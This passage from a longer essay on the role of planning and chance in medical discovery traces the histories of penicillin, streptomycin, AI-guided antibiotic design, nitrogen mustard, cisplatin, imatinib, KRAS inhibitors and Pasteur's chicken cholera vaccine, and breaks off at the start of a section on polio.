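Unlike psychiatrists, bacteriologists could test a substance overnight in a dish. This let them search for drugs deliberately, and they did so for much of the twentieth century. But penicillin, the most famous antibiotic, came from a dish that was probably not set up as a test.

### Penicillin before it was a drug

In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, was studying variants of staphylococcus, a common cause of infected wounds. He left some culture plates on the bench and opened them now and then, which let in microbes from the air. On one plate the bacteria around a large colony of mould had turned transparent and were dissolving.

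In *On the Antibacterial Action of Cultures of a Penicillium*, Fleming (1929) gave the name penicillin to the filtered broth in which he had grown the mould. A good sample stopped staphylococci from growing even at a dilution of 1 in 800, and 20 cubic centimetres injected into a rabbit did no more harm than plain broth. But it took more than four hours to kill the bacteria, and it lost most of its strength within two weeks at room temperature. Fleming demonstrated at length only a laboratory use, clearing unwanted microbes out of cultures. He also suggested a medical use, applying penicillin to infected areas or injecting it into them.

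Fleming's plate needed unusual conditions. Penicillin disrupts the wall that bacteria build as they grow, but most cells in a visible colony are already mature or dead, as Asimov Press' *The Penicillin Myth* points out. Ronald Hare, once an assistant in Fleming's department, later seeded a plate in the normal way and added Fleming's mould, which had no effect, according to The New York Review of Books. Hare's explanation was that a cool spell in London during Fleming's holiday let the mould grow first, and the heat that followed made the bacteria grow, so they met the penicillin while they were still dividing. Robert Root-Bernstein has suggested instead that Fleming was testing moulds for lysozyme, an antibacterial enzyme he had discovered some years earlier. If so, the route to penicillin was partly planned, though the discovery was still a surprise.

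Others had seen moulds hold back bacteria long before. William Roberts in Manchester and John Tyndall in London both described it in the 1870s. The biologist T. H. Huxley saw it in 1875 but recorded it only in his notebooks and one letter to Tyndall, and neither man looked for an explanation (Friday 1974, *A Microscopic Incident in a Monumental Struggle*). In 1897 the French medical student Ernest Duchesne used mould cultures to save guinea pigs from lethal doses of bacteria. He was probably working with some other substance, since penicillin kills guinea pigs (*Is that Penicillin or Pénicilline?*, Atlas of Science). By 1928 this work filled a 60-page chapter in a French book, and doctors had tried pyocyanase, a bacterial extract, on patients. The idea of a medicine made by microbes was therefore not new, but nobody had described a mould product as strong and as harmless as penicillin.

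### From mould to medicine

Penicillin research made very little progress over the next ten years. Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, cured eye infections in newborn babies with penicillin in 1930 (Henry 2019, *Etymologia*), but hardly anyone else tried it. Fleming found it too unstable and gave up.

Howard Florey became professor of pathology at Oxford in 1935 and recruited the biochemist Ernst Chain, who had fled Nazi Germany. According to Hektoen International, they agreed to start with lysozyme, an earlier discovery of Fleming's. Chain then found Fleming's 1929 paper on penicillin while reading the literature on natural antibacterial substances. Their colleague Norman Heatley found a way to extract penicillin without destroying it, by moving it from acidified water into a solvent and then back into water. In May 1940 the team gave eight mice a lethal dose of streptococci and treated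 four of them with penicillin. Only the treated mice survived. In 1941 they treated a policeman who had a severe infection. He improved until the penicillin ran out, and then died.

The next problem was making enough penicillin. In the summer of 1941 Florey and Heatley took the mould to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Andrew Moyer, who worked there, could not get one of Heatley's usual ingredients and suggested corn-steep liquor, a waste product of starch-making. The laboratory was looking for uses for farm by-products and tried the liquor in many of its fermentations. *The Discovery of Penicillin* describes an enormous rise in yield. Chemists later worked out that the liquor contains compounds the mould can build into the penicillin molecule, which Moyer could not have known. A different mould, from a cantaloupe in a market, produced six times as much penicillin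 as Fleming's.

Firms then learned to grow the mould in deep tanks, and by 1943 they were making enough of the drug for the Allied forces. According to *What's in a Name?*, they drew on the brewing industry's experience. The drug's developers knew what they wanted from 1940 onwards, and much of their plan was ordinary biochemistry and engineering, but two of the largest gains in yield came from a substitute ingredient and mould from a piece of fruit.

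### Dyes and soil

By the time Oxford researchers tested penicillin on mice, doctors already had drugs against streptococci, found through a planned search. In the 1890s the German scientist Paul Ehrlich noticed that some dyes enter particular cells, and reasoned that a dye-like compound might carry a poison into a microbe. At the German company Bayer, chemists made new dyes and Gerhard Domagk tested them on mice infected with streptococci. In 1932 a red dye called Prontosil saved the mice, and Domagk published the result in 1935. *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery* (Lewis, 2013) estimates that the search covered no more than several hundred dyes.

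Domagk found the drug he was looking for, but the dye itself contributed little to its effect. Prontosil does nothing to bacteria in a dish, so Domagk would have rejected it if he had tested it there instead of in mice. In the body, gut bacteria split it and release a colourless sulphonamide, which stops other bacteria from making folic acid. Researchers at the Pasteur Institute in Paris worked out in 1935 that the sulphonamide was effective on its own. Chemists had known how to make it since 1908, so any firm could sell it.

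Selman Waksman, a soil microbiologist at Rutgers University in New Jersey, turned what had happened on Fleming's plate into a routine. *High-Throughput Screening of Biodiversity for Antibiotic Discovery* outlines the central steps, which ran roughly as follows:

1. Dilute a soil sample in water and spread it on agar, a nutrient jelly, so that single cells grow into separate colonies.
2. Pick out the actinomycetes, a group of thread-forming soil bacteria that includes *Streptomyces*.
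3. Pour a second layer of agar over them, seeded with the bacterium you want to kill.
4. Wait for that bacterium to grow, and look for clear rings where it hasn't.
5. Grow the colony at the centre of a ring in liquid, and dilute the liquid step by step to find the weakest concentration that still works.
6. Purify the active compound and test it in animals.

The last step ruled out the group's early finds, actinomycin (isolated in 1940) and streptothricin (1942), because both were too toxic. In 1943 Albert Schatz, a doctoral student working in the basement with a dangerous strain of tuberculosis, found streptomycin. *Streptomyces from traditional medicine* traces it to two isolates, one from heavily manured soil and the other from a chicken's gizzard. Streptomycin was the first effective drug against tuberculosis. Drug companies copied the method and over the next 20 years used it to find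 most of the major classes of antibiotics.

Waksman could predict that he would find microbes whose products kill other microbes, and what those products would be good for, but not which microbe or molecule he would find. The same is true of every screen described below that tests unknown material.

### Without Fleming's plate

Soil screening would probably have produced streptomycin even without Fleming's chance observation. Judging by the dates, Waksman's inspiration was more likely his former student René Dubos than Fleming, whom *Streptomyces from traditional medicine* credits. In 1939 Dubos reported an antibacterial substance that he had deliberately sought in soil bacteria, and *History of the streptothricin antibiotics* dates Waksman's first successes to 1940, when penicillin had only just cured its first mice. Drug companies, however, took up soil screening after penicillin had shown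 that a microbe's product could be a very profitable drug, and they might well have waited without that example.

It is harder to say who would have found penicillin. Fleming tested eight other strains of *Penicillium*, and the only active one looked exactly like his own. Charles Thom, the government's leading expert on moulds, had just one other producer in a collection of 1,000 strains. If one strain in 1,000 makes penicillin, somebody testing moulds at random would need to test about 700 for an even chance of finding it. Waksman's group tested far more soil microbes than that, at least 10,000, but concentrated on actinomycetes rather than moulds. Some actinomycetes make chemical relatives of penicillin, and Lewis thinks fungi originally acquired the genes from them, so soil screens might still have led to the same family of drugs. A delay of some years, which would have included the Second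 World War, seems more likely than no penicillin at all.

### Why the same compounds kept turning up

By the 1960s soil screening was mostly finding antibiotics that were already known. If a fraction *f* of strains makes a compound, the chance of finding it in *n* strains is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. According to Lewis, nearly 10% of streptomycetes make streptothricin, 1% make streptomycin and 0.1% make tetracycline. Waksman therefore had a 63% chance of finding streptomycin within his first 100 strains. Finding erythromycin took about 200,000 strains, and daptomycin, discovered in 1986, is estimated to occur in one strain in five million.

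Richard Baltz calculated from such figures that finding the next useful class of antibiotics would require testing about ten million strains. A company that tested that many would also find around a million strains that produce streptothricin, 100,000 that produce streptomycin and 10,000 that produce tetracycline. All of these leave a clear ring in the agar, so for a long time chemists had to purify a compound before they could tell whether it was new.

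Lewis thinks odds of one in ten million for finding a new compound may be too pessimistic. Researchers at Merck rescreened an old collection using bacteria that were short of one essential enzyme, which let them detect even weak inhibitors of that enzyme. They found platensimycin, which belongs to a new class and which researchers had probably detected in earlier tests and ignored. With screens like that, Lewis puts the odds closer to one in 10,000 or 100,000.

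### An accident in the chemistry, and a plan that failed

Chemists also made an accidental discovery in the 1960s. The usual account is that George Lesher's group at the American firm Sterling-Winthrop was making the malaria drug chloroquine when it found that an unwanted by-product had a weak effect on bacteria. The group made related compounds, and one of them, nalidixic acid, became a treatment for urinary infections. Lewis calls it a "rather unremarkable" starting point, but chemists deliberately improved it into the fluoroquinolones, including ciprofloxacin. These became one of only two classes of synthetic antibiotics in the 50 years before his review.

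In 1995 scientists published the first complete genome of a bacterium, *Haemophilus influenzae*, which Fleming had used penicillin to isolate. Companies could now search for antibiotics far more rationally than Waksman had, by comparing genomes, choosing a protein that many harmful bacteria need and humans lack, and using robots to test huge numbers of chemicals against it.

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) tried it on a large scale from 1995 to 2001, evaluating more than 300 genes, and David Payne and colleagues at the company described the results in *Drugs for bad bugs* (2007). According to *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases*, 160 of the genes proved essential to the bacteria, GSK ran screens against 70 of them, 16 screens gave any hits, and five led to a lead compound, meaning one good enough to develop further. Vallance (2014), then GSK's head of research, compared this 7%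 success rate with an industry average of 80% for leads across all kinds of disease. Pfizer had done no better, with four leads from 62 screens.

Many chemicals blocked the purified target protein but could not get into the bacterial cell, and this was a bigger problem than the targets themselves. Gram-negative bacteria, which include many dangerous species, have an extra outer membrane that keeps most drugs out and pumps that expel what leaks through. The companies' chemical collections made this worse. *Antibacterial Discovery* calls it a fatal assumption that they contained anything like antibiotics, which are often large molecules and too complex for chemists to make. Firms had also filtered their collections for properties that suit pills acting on human cells. Antibiotics also work at concentrations a hundred to a thousand times higher than most other drugs, so even slight toxicity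 becomes a serious problem.

Janssen avoided the first problem by testing chemicals on a whole living bacterium, a fast-growing relative of the one that causes tuberculosis. Any chemical that worked must therefore have been able to enter the cell. The screen led to bedaquiline, which US regulators approved in 2012. The drug's target turned out to be an enzyme that humans also have in a slightly different form, so a company choosing targets by the rule above would have rejected it.

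### Microbes that would not grow

Waksman's method works only on microbes that grow in a laboratory, and about 99% of species do not. Some companies tried to avoid this problem by copying DNA straight from soil into ordinary bacteria, but they never got more than a few compounds a year. Growing the microbes in their natural environment has worked better. Researchers seal diluted soil between two membranes and put this "diffusion chamber" back in the ground. Nutrients and chemical signals from neighbouring microbes seep in, and up to 40% of the cells form colonies. After several rounds in the chamber, many also grow in a dish.

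In 2015 Lewis's group and the company NovoBiotic used a version of this method to find teixobactin, which kills staphylococci and the tuberculosis bacterium but not most Gram-negative bacteria. In 2025 a group at McMaster University in Canada reported lariocidin, which came from soil in a back garden. The group had let the soil bacteria grow for about a year, long enough for slow-growing species to appear. Lariocidin works against some Gram-negative bacteria, and it attacks the cell's protein-making machinery at a site that other antibiotics don't target. Both teams had said beforehand that they expected slow-growing or hard-to-grow microbes to make new compounds.

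### Searching with machine learning

In antibiotic discovery, machine learning is mostly used to choose which compounds to test. Researchers first measure how well a few thousand compounds stop a bacterium from growing. They then train a neural network on the results. The network treats each molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines. It builds a description of the whole molecule by combining information about each atom and its neighbours, and learns which descriptions predict that a compound will stop growth. It can then score millions of untested compounds. The researchers discard those that look toxic or too similar to existing antibiotics, and test the highest-scoring compounds that remain.

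The training data come from tests on whole cells, so they reflect both whether a compound gets into the cell and what it does there. GSK's tests on purified proteins could not show whether a compound would get in.

The first well-known success was halicin, in 2020. Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at MIT trained a network on 2,335 compounds tested against *E. coli* and used it to rank about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates. Halicin, which had failed as a diabetes drug, scored highly and cleared resistant infections in mice. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* notes how little halicin resembles known antibiotics. The team only learned how it works afterwards.

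Newer systems design molecules instead of picking them from a list. *Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Proteome-Wide Target Prioritization for Drug Discovery against Multidrug-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae* describes one such project, by Aarti Krishnan and colleagues at MIT in 2025. Their models generated more than 36 million candidates. The team tested 24, and seven killed bacteria selectively. One of them, NG1, reduced gonorrhoea infection in mice. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for antimicrobial discovery and optimization* warns that such models commonly propose molecules nobody can make, or repeat structures from their training data. The 2026 system *SyntheMol-RL* addresses the first problem by assembling molecules only from available building blocks, which still leaves 46 billion possibilities. Its developers made 79 of its designs. Thirteen were potent against *Staphylococcus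 aureus*, seven of those were unlike known antibiotics, and one, synthecin, worked on infected wounds in mice.

Other groups have used AI at different stages of the search. Stokes's group, by then at McMaster, found the antibiotic enterololin by ordinary screening. To learn how it worked, they used a model to predict which protein complex it binds, and laboratory experiments published in 2025 confirmed the prediction. *Scientists infected a 'vagina on a chip' with gonorrhea* (Nahas, 2026) describes a team that used AI to sift six million molecules, then cleared an infection in a laboratory model of human tissue with the selected molecule.

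In October 2026 the start-up Radical Numerics announced that a patient with a resistant *E. coli* infection had received viruses designed by its AI model to attack the bacteria. *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection* (Bender, 2026) describes the treatment as personalised for that patient. The mixture of viruses eliminated the patient's bacteria in the laboratory, but the company has not said whether the patient got better (EconoTimes, *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient*, 2026).

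Researchers who used models to pick or design antibiotics chose the bacterium and knew what a successful compound would be for, but not what it would look like or, for halicin, how it would kill. Waksman was in much the same position. A model, however, produces its candidates before anybody tests them, so those that succeed count as foreseen, as do successful drugs near the top of a ranked list of existing drugs.

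| Advance | Aim | Route foreseen? | Finding foreseen? | Use foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin, the 1928 plate | Study staphylococcus, by the usual account | No | No | Only the general idea of a medicine from microbes |
| Penicillin as a drug | Purify it, then treat infections | Mostly, but not the gains in yield | Largely, from Fleming's paper | Yes, from 1929 |
| Sulfa drugs | Cure bacterial infections | Yes | The effect, but not the part of the molecule behind it | Yes |
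| Streptomycin | Find antibiotics in soil | Yes | The kind of substance, but not the molecule | Yes |
| Nalidixic acid | Make a malaria drug | No | No | No, though the need was known |
| GSK's screens | New antibiotics from genomes | Yes, and followed | No, the leads mostly failed to appear | Yes, but not achieved |
| Teixobactin and lariocidin | Antibiotics from neglected microbes | Yes | The kind of substance, but not the molecule | Yes, but still to be achieved |
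| Halicin, NG1 and synthecin | New antibiotics | Yes | Yes, by the models, before testing | Yes, but shown only in animals |

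## Cancer drugs: from war gases to designed inhibitors

Penicillin does people little harm because it attacks the cell wall, which bacteria have and human cells lack. Cancer cells grow from the patient's own cells, so for a long time doctors knew of no comparable difference to exploit. They relied on surgery and radiation, neither of which could clear a cancer that had spread through the body. The first drugs to reach such cancers killed many kinds of dividing cells, and the earliest was chemically related to a weapon used in war.

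### Nitrogen mustard and the Bari story

Mustard gas is an oily liquid that blisters the skin, eyes and lungs, and it also damages the blood. In 1919 Edward Krumbhaar, an American medical officer who had treated gassed soldiers in France, reported that their white blood cell counts had fallen, most of all in the men who died (*Getting Lost in the Cell*). He and Helen Krumbhaar also found that the gas had depleted the victims' bone marrow, where blood cells form (*Drug Combination in Cancer Treatment*).

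HistoryNet's *Debunking the legend that chemotherapy came from a WWII tragedy* describes how the pathologist Isaac Berenblum put mustard gas on mice in the 1920s, expecting the irritation to speed up their tumours, and found that it held them back instead. In 1931, doctors at Memorial Hospital in New York reported some success treating 13 skin cancer patients with a diluted solution of mustard gas, but they did not continue the work.

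Early in 1942 the US government hired Yale University to study war gases and find antidotes. Two pharmacologists there, Louis Goodman and Alfred Gilman, worked on nitrogen mustard, a newer compound with a nitrogen atom in place of mustard gas's sulphur. According to the Royal Society of Chemistry, they judged antidotes by how fast lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, disappeared from rabbits. A poison that destroyed lymphocytes might also destroy a lymphoma, a cancer made of them. They borrowed a mouse with a large lymphoma from a colleague, and its tumour shrank after two doses of nitrogen mustard.

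Their first patient was a factory worker known as JD, whose lymphoma no longer responded to radiation. According to Schiff's *Pioneers in chemotherapy*, which follows JD's hospital record, he had his first injection on 27 August 1942, at a dose based on the rabbit experiments. A month later the tumours in his neck and armpits had gone, but the cancer was back by mid-October. A third course of injections did little, and he died on 1 December.

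Stewart Alexander, an army doctor at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, was also giving nitrogen mustard to rabbits, and their white blood cells almost disappeared. His team found no similar report in the literature, although Krumbhaar's paper had been published 23 years earlier. Alexander described the results in a secret memorandum in June 1942 and asked to study the compound as a cancer treatment, but his superiors refused because it would not help the war effort. Kohn, in *Drugs Against Cancer*, says in one passage that the Yale team received this memorandum, but in another only that they presumably did. Chabner and Roberts (2005), in *Chemotherapy and the war on cancer*, instead trace Yale's reasoning to autopsies of soldiers from the First World War.

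On 2 December 1943 German bombers attacked the Italian port of Bari and sank an American ship with a secret cargo of 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The mustard mixed with oil on the water, and rescued sailors lay for hours in clothing soaked with it. At least 83 servicemen died of mustard exposure within a month. The army sent Alexander to investigate, and in the patients' records he saw white cells disappearing as they had in his rabbits. JD had started treatment 15 months before the raid and died a year before it, so the raid did not give doctors the idea of chemotherapy, as the popular story claims.

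Alexander's report on Bari did help to raise money. According to Jennet Conant in Smithsonian Magazine, Cornelius Rhoads, head of the Chemical Warfare Service's medical division, used it together with the Yale results to persuade the General Motors executives Alfred Sloan and Charles Kettering to pay for a cancer institute. Kohn adds that the report revived research that had languished after disappointing results in later patients. That may be too strong, since Wang, in *Chemotherapy's hidden origins*, reports that Goodman kept treating patients with doctors elsewhere after the Yale group broke up in June 1943. Kohn also suggests that Bari may have directed attention to lymphomas, but the Yale group had already treated lymphomas in a mouse and in JD.

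The wrong order of events got into print early because the military kept the Yale trial secret until 1946. *Nitrogen Mustard Therapy* (Bortz and Haden, about 1947) said that the medical profession had ignored the drug until Bari suggested its value. In the 1950s Rhoads was sending enquirers a speech in which he named Bari as the ultimate source of the treatment, according to American Heritage's *Disaster In Bari*. A World Health Organization monograph repeated the story in 2003, and the review *DNA repair mechanisms in cancer development and therapy* calls Bari the "critical link". *First FDA-Approved Chemo Agent Turns 60* (Bates, 2009) dated JD's first injection to early December 1942, when he was already dead. Doctors at Yale found his lost records only in 2010.

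US regulators approved nitrogen mustard in March 1949, well before anyone knew how it worked. The molecule has two reactive arms, and versions with only one arm had no useful effect, so researchers suspected that it linked two things together. In the 1960s Kohn showed that it links the two strands of DNA. Each arm bonds to guanine, one of DNA's four bases, and the cell cannot copy its DNA because the linked strands cannot separate.

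### Cisplatin

Some early cancer drugs had a more deliberate origin. Sidney Farber, a pathologist in Boston, noticed that folic acid seemed to make childhood leukaemia grow faster. He worked with chemists to make compounds that would block the vitamin, and these produced the first remissions in the disease in the late 1940s. In 1955 Congress set up a national programme that tested more than 11,000 compounds against cancer in its first five years. Even this systematic screening produced surprises, such as when a chemical that a company had made as an ink and sent in became the starting point for mitoxantrone (*Historical Perspective and Current Trends in Anticancer Drug Development*). By one count, luck played some part in the history of about 35% of cancer drugs.

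Kohn points out that the screens would have missed cisplatin, because they tested carbon-based chemicals and cisplatin contains no carbon. Barnett Rosenberg, a physicist who had turned to biology, joined Michigan State University in 1961. He saw a pattern in pictures of dividing cells that looked like iron filings around a bar magnet, and wondered whether an electric field could affect cell division.

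Rosenberg grew the bacterium *E. coli* in a liquid between two electrodes made of platinum, which he chose because chemists thought it inert. When he switched on the current, the cells stopped dividing but kept growing, and some became filaments up to 300 times their normal length. When he switched it off, they divided again. In *Interview with Barnett Rosenberg on February 2, 2001* (Rosenberg and Charnley, 2001), he recalls that his group took two years to discover that the electric field itself had no effect. The current was dissolving a little platinum, which combined with ammonium chloride in the liquid, and the resulting chemical produced filaments without any current.

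Identifying the chemical took another two years. The group's first candidate was wrong, and ultraviolet light had to alter the platinum compounds in the solution before they became active (*Metallodrugs*). Thomas Krigas, working with Rosenberg, then made a related compound with two fewer chlorine atoms and found it more potent (*The Role of Tumour Metabolism in Cisplatin Resistance*). This compound has two forms with the same atoms, and only cisplatin, the form with its two chlorines side by side, works against cancer. Chemists had known of cisplatin since the 1840s.

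The filaments were a sign of damaged DNA. Inside a cell, cisplatin loses its chlorines and bonds to guanine at the same atom as nitrogen mustard does, though it links two guanines on the same strand more often than on opposite strands. Bacteria respond to such damage with a set of repair genes called the SOS response. *Culture media, DMSO and efflux affect the antibacterial activity of cisplatin* reports that cisplatin activates this response. One of the proteins these genes encode blocks the ring that would pinch the cell in two, so the cell keeps growing longer without dividing.

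Kohn notes that X-rays and nitrogen mustard, both cancer treatments, were already known to turn bacteria into filaments, which gave Rosenberg a reason to try the compound on tumours. Rosenberg remembered thinking about cancer earlier, when he still believed the electric field was causing the effect and hoped to find a frequency that would stop only tumour cells from dividing. But he said this more than 30 years later, and *The Role of Tumour Metabolism* says he was looking for disinfectants. Without a record from the time, his hope does not count as foresight.

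Cisplatin made large tumours disappear in mice. Staff at the National Cancer Institute (NCI) were reluctant to put a heavy metal into patients, but they repeated the tests, got the same results and offered Rosenberg a grant. The NCI's *The "Accidental" Cure* dates the first NCI-funded trials in patients to 1972 and the drug's approval to 1978. Combined with other drugs, cisplatin cures more than 90% of testicular cancers.

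Chabner and Roberts write that Rosenberg discovered cisplatin while working on a National Cancer Institute contract, which suggests that the discovery came from directed cancer research. But in Rosenberg's own account, the institute funded him after the mouse experiments, and he credits the discovery to a university president who let him study whatever he liked. The institute's directed programme then developed cisplatin into a medicine.

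### Imatinib

Imatinib, sold as Gleevec or Glivec, is the usual example of a cancer drug designed from knowledge of its target. It treats chronic myeloid leukaemia (CML), in which the bone marrow makes far too many white blood cells. In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford, in Philadelphia, reported that the cancer cells of people with CML contained an unusually small chromosome, which became known as the Philadelphia chromosome. In 1973 Janet Rowley showed that it forms when chromosomes 9 and 22 exchange pieces. During the 1980s several groups found that the exchange joins two genes, BCR and ABL, and that cells use the joined gene to make an abnormal enzyme, BCR-ABL. In 1990 researchers put the joined gene into the bone marrow of mice, which developed a similar leukaemia. This was strong evidence that BCR-ABL caused the disease.

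BCR-ABL is a kinase, an enzyme that moves a phosphate group from ATP, the cell's energy source, to another protein. The phosphate often acts as a switch. Normal ABL is active only at certain times, but BCR-ABL is always active, which keeps the cells dividing. A kinase inhibitor such as imatinib occupies the pocket where ATP would fit, so the enzyme has no phosphate to pass on. Since human cells have about 500 kinases and nearly all of them use ATP, many chemists doubted that a drug could block one without blocking too many others.

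Nicholas Lydon, Jürg Zimmermann and colleagues at Ciba-Geigy in Basel were looking for inhibitors of several kinases. Their screen for compounds that blocked one called protein kinase C gave them a weak and unselective starting compound. They improved it in stages:

- Adding a pyridine ring made it more active in cells.
- Adding an amide group made it block BCR-ABL and some related kinases.
- Adding a single methyl group removed its effect on protein kinase C.
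- Adding a piperazine ring made it soluble enough to work as a pill.

Brian Druker in Oregon, who had pressed for a drug against CML, tested the company's best compounds on patients' cells. He reported in 1996 that one of them killed leukaemia cells and spared most normal ones. Trials began in 1998. Of the 54 patients in the first trial who took at least 300 milligrams a day, 53 saw their blood counts return to normal, although standard treatment had already failed them. Chabner and Roberts record that the drug was approved in 2001.

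The main trial, IRIS, randomly assigned 1,106 newly diagnosed patients to imatinib or to the best existing drug treatment, interferon with cytarabine. After 18 months, doctors found no cells with the Philadelphia chromosome in the bone marrow of 76% of the imatinib group, compared with 14% of the comparison group. Most of the comparison group later switched to imatinib, so the trial could not measure the drug's full effect on survival. But 83% of those assigned to imatinib were alive after ten years, while the disease had previously killed people typically within about five.

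### What the designers did not expect

Some of the earlier discoveries that made imatinib possible were accidents. Nowell could see chromosomes clearly because he had rinsed his slides with tap water, which swelled the cells. In 1979 Tony Hunter found that some kinases attach phosphate to tyrosine, one of the building blocks of proteins. He found this partly because he had used an old solution whose acidity had drifted. A fresh one would not have separated the tyrosine product from another product. BCR-ABL turned out to be a kinase that acts on tyrosine.

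The chemists also had no picture of their drug attached to its target. John Kuriyan's group in New York obtained one in 2000 and found that imatinib fits ABL only when the enzyme is folded into an inactive shape, which nobody had designed it to do. Kinases have similar active shapes but more varied inactive ones, which helps explain why the drug is so selective.

Imatinib also blocks a kinase called KIT. In 1998 Japanese researchers reported that KIT mutations drive most gastrointestinal stromal tumours, a rare cancer of the gut wall (see also Latosińska and Latosińska, *Anticancer Drug Discovery*). Chemotherapy did almost nothing for patients with these tumours. In 2000 doctors in Helsinki gave imatinib to one such patient, and her tumours shrank within weeks. In a trial of 147 patients, tumours shrank substantially in just over half. Ciba-Geigy had not planned this use, but the KIT finding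 gave doctors good reason to expect the drug to work before they treated anyone.

Resistance was less surprising, since JD's lymphoma had stopped responding to nitrogen mustard within months. In 2001 Charles Sawyers's group in Los Angeles found that some relapsed patients had a mutation that changes one amino acid in the ATP pocket, so that imatinib no longer fits. Companies then designed drugs for many of the mutant enzymes, including ponatinib for this one. Some patients could stop treatment, which was a welcome surprise. In a French trial, about 40% of those who stopped after at least two years without detectable leukaemia stayed free of it.

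### KRAS

In 1982 researchers found that mutations in RAS genes cause human cancers. One of these genes, KRAS, is mutated in about 90% of pancreatic cancers and many lung and bowel cancers. The KRAS protein is a switch that is on when it holds a molecule called GTP. Companies had an obvious target, but the method behind imatinib did not work on it. KRAS binds GTP so tightly, and cells contain so much GTP, that no drug could realistically compete for the pocket where it binds. The rest of the protein seemed too smooth for a drug to bind to, and for 30 years many scientists called KRAS undruggable.

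Kevan Shokat's group in San Francisco found a way to target KRAS by working on a single mutation, G12C, which puts the reactive building block cysteine into the protein. They tested 480 small molecules that could bond to the cysteine, and in 2013 described a pocket beside it that opens when a suitable molecule binds and that earlier images had not shown. Amgen used this pocket to develop sotorasib, which locks KRAS in its off state. In the drug's first large trial, lung tumours shrank substantially in 37% of patients, and the FDA approved it in 2021. In a later randomised trial, sotorasib held the cancer back for a median of 5.6 months, against 4.5 for chemotherapy, but patients taking it did not live longer than those given chemotherapy.

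Newer drugs and combinations have done better. In January 2025 the FDA approved sotorasib with an antibody, panitumumab, for bowel cancers with the G12C mutation, after a trial in which the pair delayed growth for 5.6 months, against 2.2 for standard treatment. The Californian company Revolution Medicines has drugs that block KRAS in its on state. They stick KRAS to a common protein called cyclophilin A, which then interferes with KRAS's signals. Thalidomide's successors in myeloma also work by sticking two proteins together. In 2025 the company reported that one of its drugs, zoldonrasib, had shrunk tumours in 11 of 18 people with lung cancers carrying a different mutation, G12D. Another, daraxonrasib, acts on many RAS mutations. In a large randomised trial that the company reported in 2026, people with previously treated pancreatic cancer that had spread lived for a median of about 13 months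 on daraxonrasib, against about 7 on chemotherapy.

### Success rates

Chabner and Roberts report that fewer than 10% of the cancer drugs that entered trials between 1970 and 1990 won approval in the United States. Scientists at Cancer Research UK later studied 974 cancer drugs and estimated that 18% of those entering trials would reach the market. According to ecancer's *Intelligent cancer drug development boosts success rates*, kinase inhibitors were almost three times as likely to reach patients as other cancer drugs between 1995 and 2007.

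This is good evidence that it helps to know what drives a cancer. It is weaker evidence for planning in general, because most of the other drugs also came from deliberate programmes. The successes are not all independent, since several kinase inhibitors were follow-ups to imatinib that targeted the same enzyme. Counting approvals also gives equal weight to a drug that delays a tumour's growth by a month and one that turns a fatal leukaemia into a manageable disease.

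Of the three main drugs, only cisplatin was a surprise in every respect. Published work on mustard gas had pointed towards nitrogen mustard's effect and its use, though the effect astonished the people who rediscovered it in 1942.

| Drug | Aim | Route foreseen? | Finding foreseen? | Use foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen mustard | Find antidotes to war gases | No | Largely, from gassed soldiers and Berenblum's mice | Yes, from work on mustard gas by 1931 |
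| Cisplatin | Test whether electric fields affect cell division | No | No | No, though the need was known |
| Imatinib, CML | Block BCR-ABL and other kinases | Mostly, but not the way it binds | Yes | Yes |
| Imatinib, stromal tumours | The same | Only after the KIT discovery in 1998 | Yes, by then | Yes, before the first patient |
| KRAS inhibitors | Block mutant KRAS | No, the pocket was unknown until 2013 | Yes | Yes, from the 1980s |

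## Vaccines: planned programmes and their unexpected steps

Cancer researchers spent decades looking for a difference between tumours and healthy tissue that a drug could exploit. Vaccine developers had a working example from 1796, when Edward Jenner showed that cowpox, a mild infection, protects people against smallpox. After that, people often proposed vaccines against other diseases long before they could make them. The aim, the use and part of the method were therefore usually clear from the start. But several of the programmes below stalled until somebody supplied an enabling step, meaning an earlier result that the vaccine needed, and some of those steps were surprises.

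### Chicken cholera

In the usual story, Louis Pasteur left cultures of the chicken cholera bacterium in his Paris laboratory over the summer of 1879. That autumn he injected hens with an old culture, and they fell ill but recovered. He then gave the same hens a fresh, deadly culture, and they survived. Émile Duclaux, who succeeded Pasteur as head of the Pasteur Institute, published a version of this story in 1896. Versions still circulate and, according to AnimalResearch.info, Pasteur found the vaccine "by chance, after forgetting one of his cultures", in the summer of 1880.

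Pasteur's family kept his laboratory notebooks private for decades. Cadeddu (1985) compared them with the story in *Pasteur et le choléra des poules* and found no such experiment. In a note dated 4 March 1880, Pasteur wrote that he had asked his assistant Émile Roux, by letter, to restart four cultures set aside in July. They grew so slowly that Roux thought they were dead. He injected two hens with the most recent July culture, and they lived. Eight days later he injected the same hens with one of the slow cultures, and both died within four days, whereas in the story they survive.

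Other hens did survive unexpectedly that December. *Tentative d'approche d'une partie du cheminement de Pasteur à l'origine de l'invention* (Trehiou, 2016) gives the dates. On 5 December Pasteur injected ten hens with a culture descended from the blood of one of Roux's dead birds, and all ten lived. A week later they also survived a culture that killed hens fresh from the market. On 18 December he wondered whether the first culture had been weak enough to vaccinate them, but by the end of the month he was calling the idea an illusion. He changed his mind in January, after a deadly culture killed eight new hens but not eight that had already received a weak one. On 23 January he wrote that he had demonstrated vaccination. He first publicly suggested in October that oxygen weakened the bacteria.

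Chance had some importance in the discovery, although Cadeddu concludes that it had none. Pasteur noted on 20 December that bacteria had gone by mistake into broth that had turned acid over the holidays. The resulting culture was the one that spared all twelve hens in a test in early January. Cadeddu suspects that Roux had been trying acid broth on purpose, but accepts that this may be impossible to prove.

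Pasteur was looking for a vaccine. Roux recalled him saying in 1878 that they must immunise against the diseases whose microbes they could grow. A notebook entry from early 1879 is better evidence. After a hen that had eaten contaminated bread survived an injection, Pasteur wrote that vaccinating hens might be possible. He had foreseen the aim and the use, but he found the method by chance, partly through a mistake with the broth.

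### Polio

Researchers also wanted a polio vaccine long before they could make a safe one. In 1935 two American teams gave thousands of children vaccines made from the spinal cords of infected monkeys. Some of the children developed polio soon afterwards, and several died.

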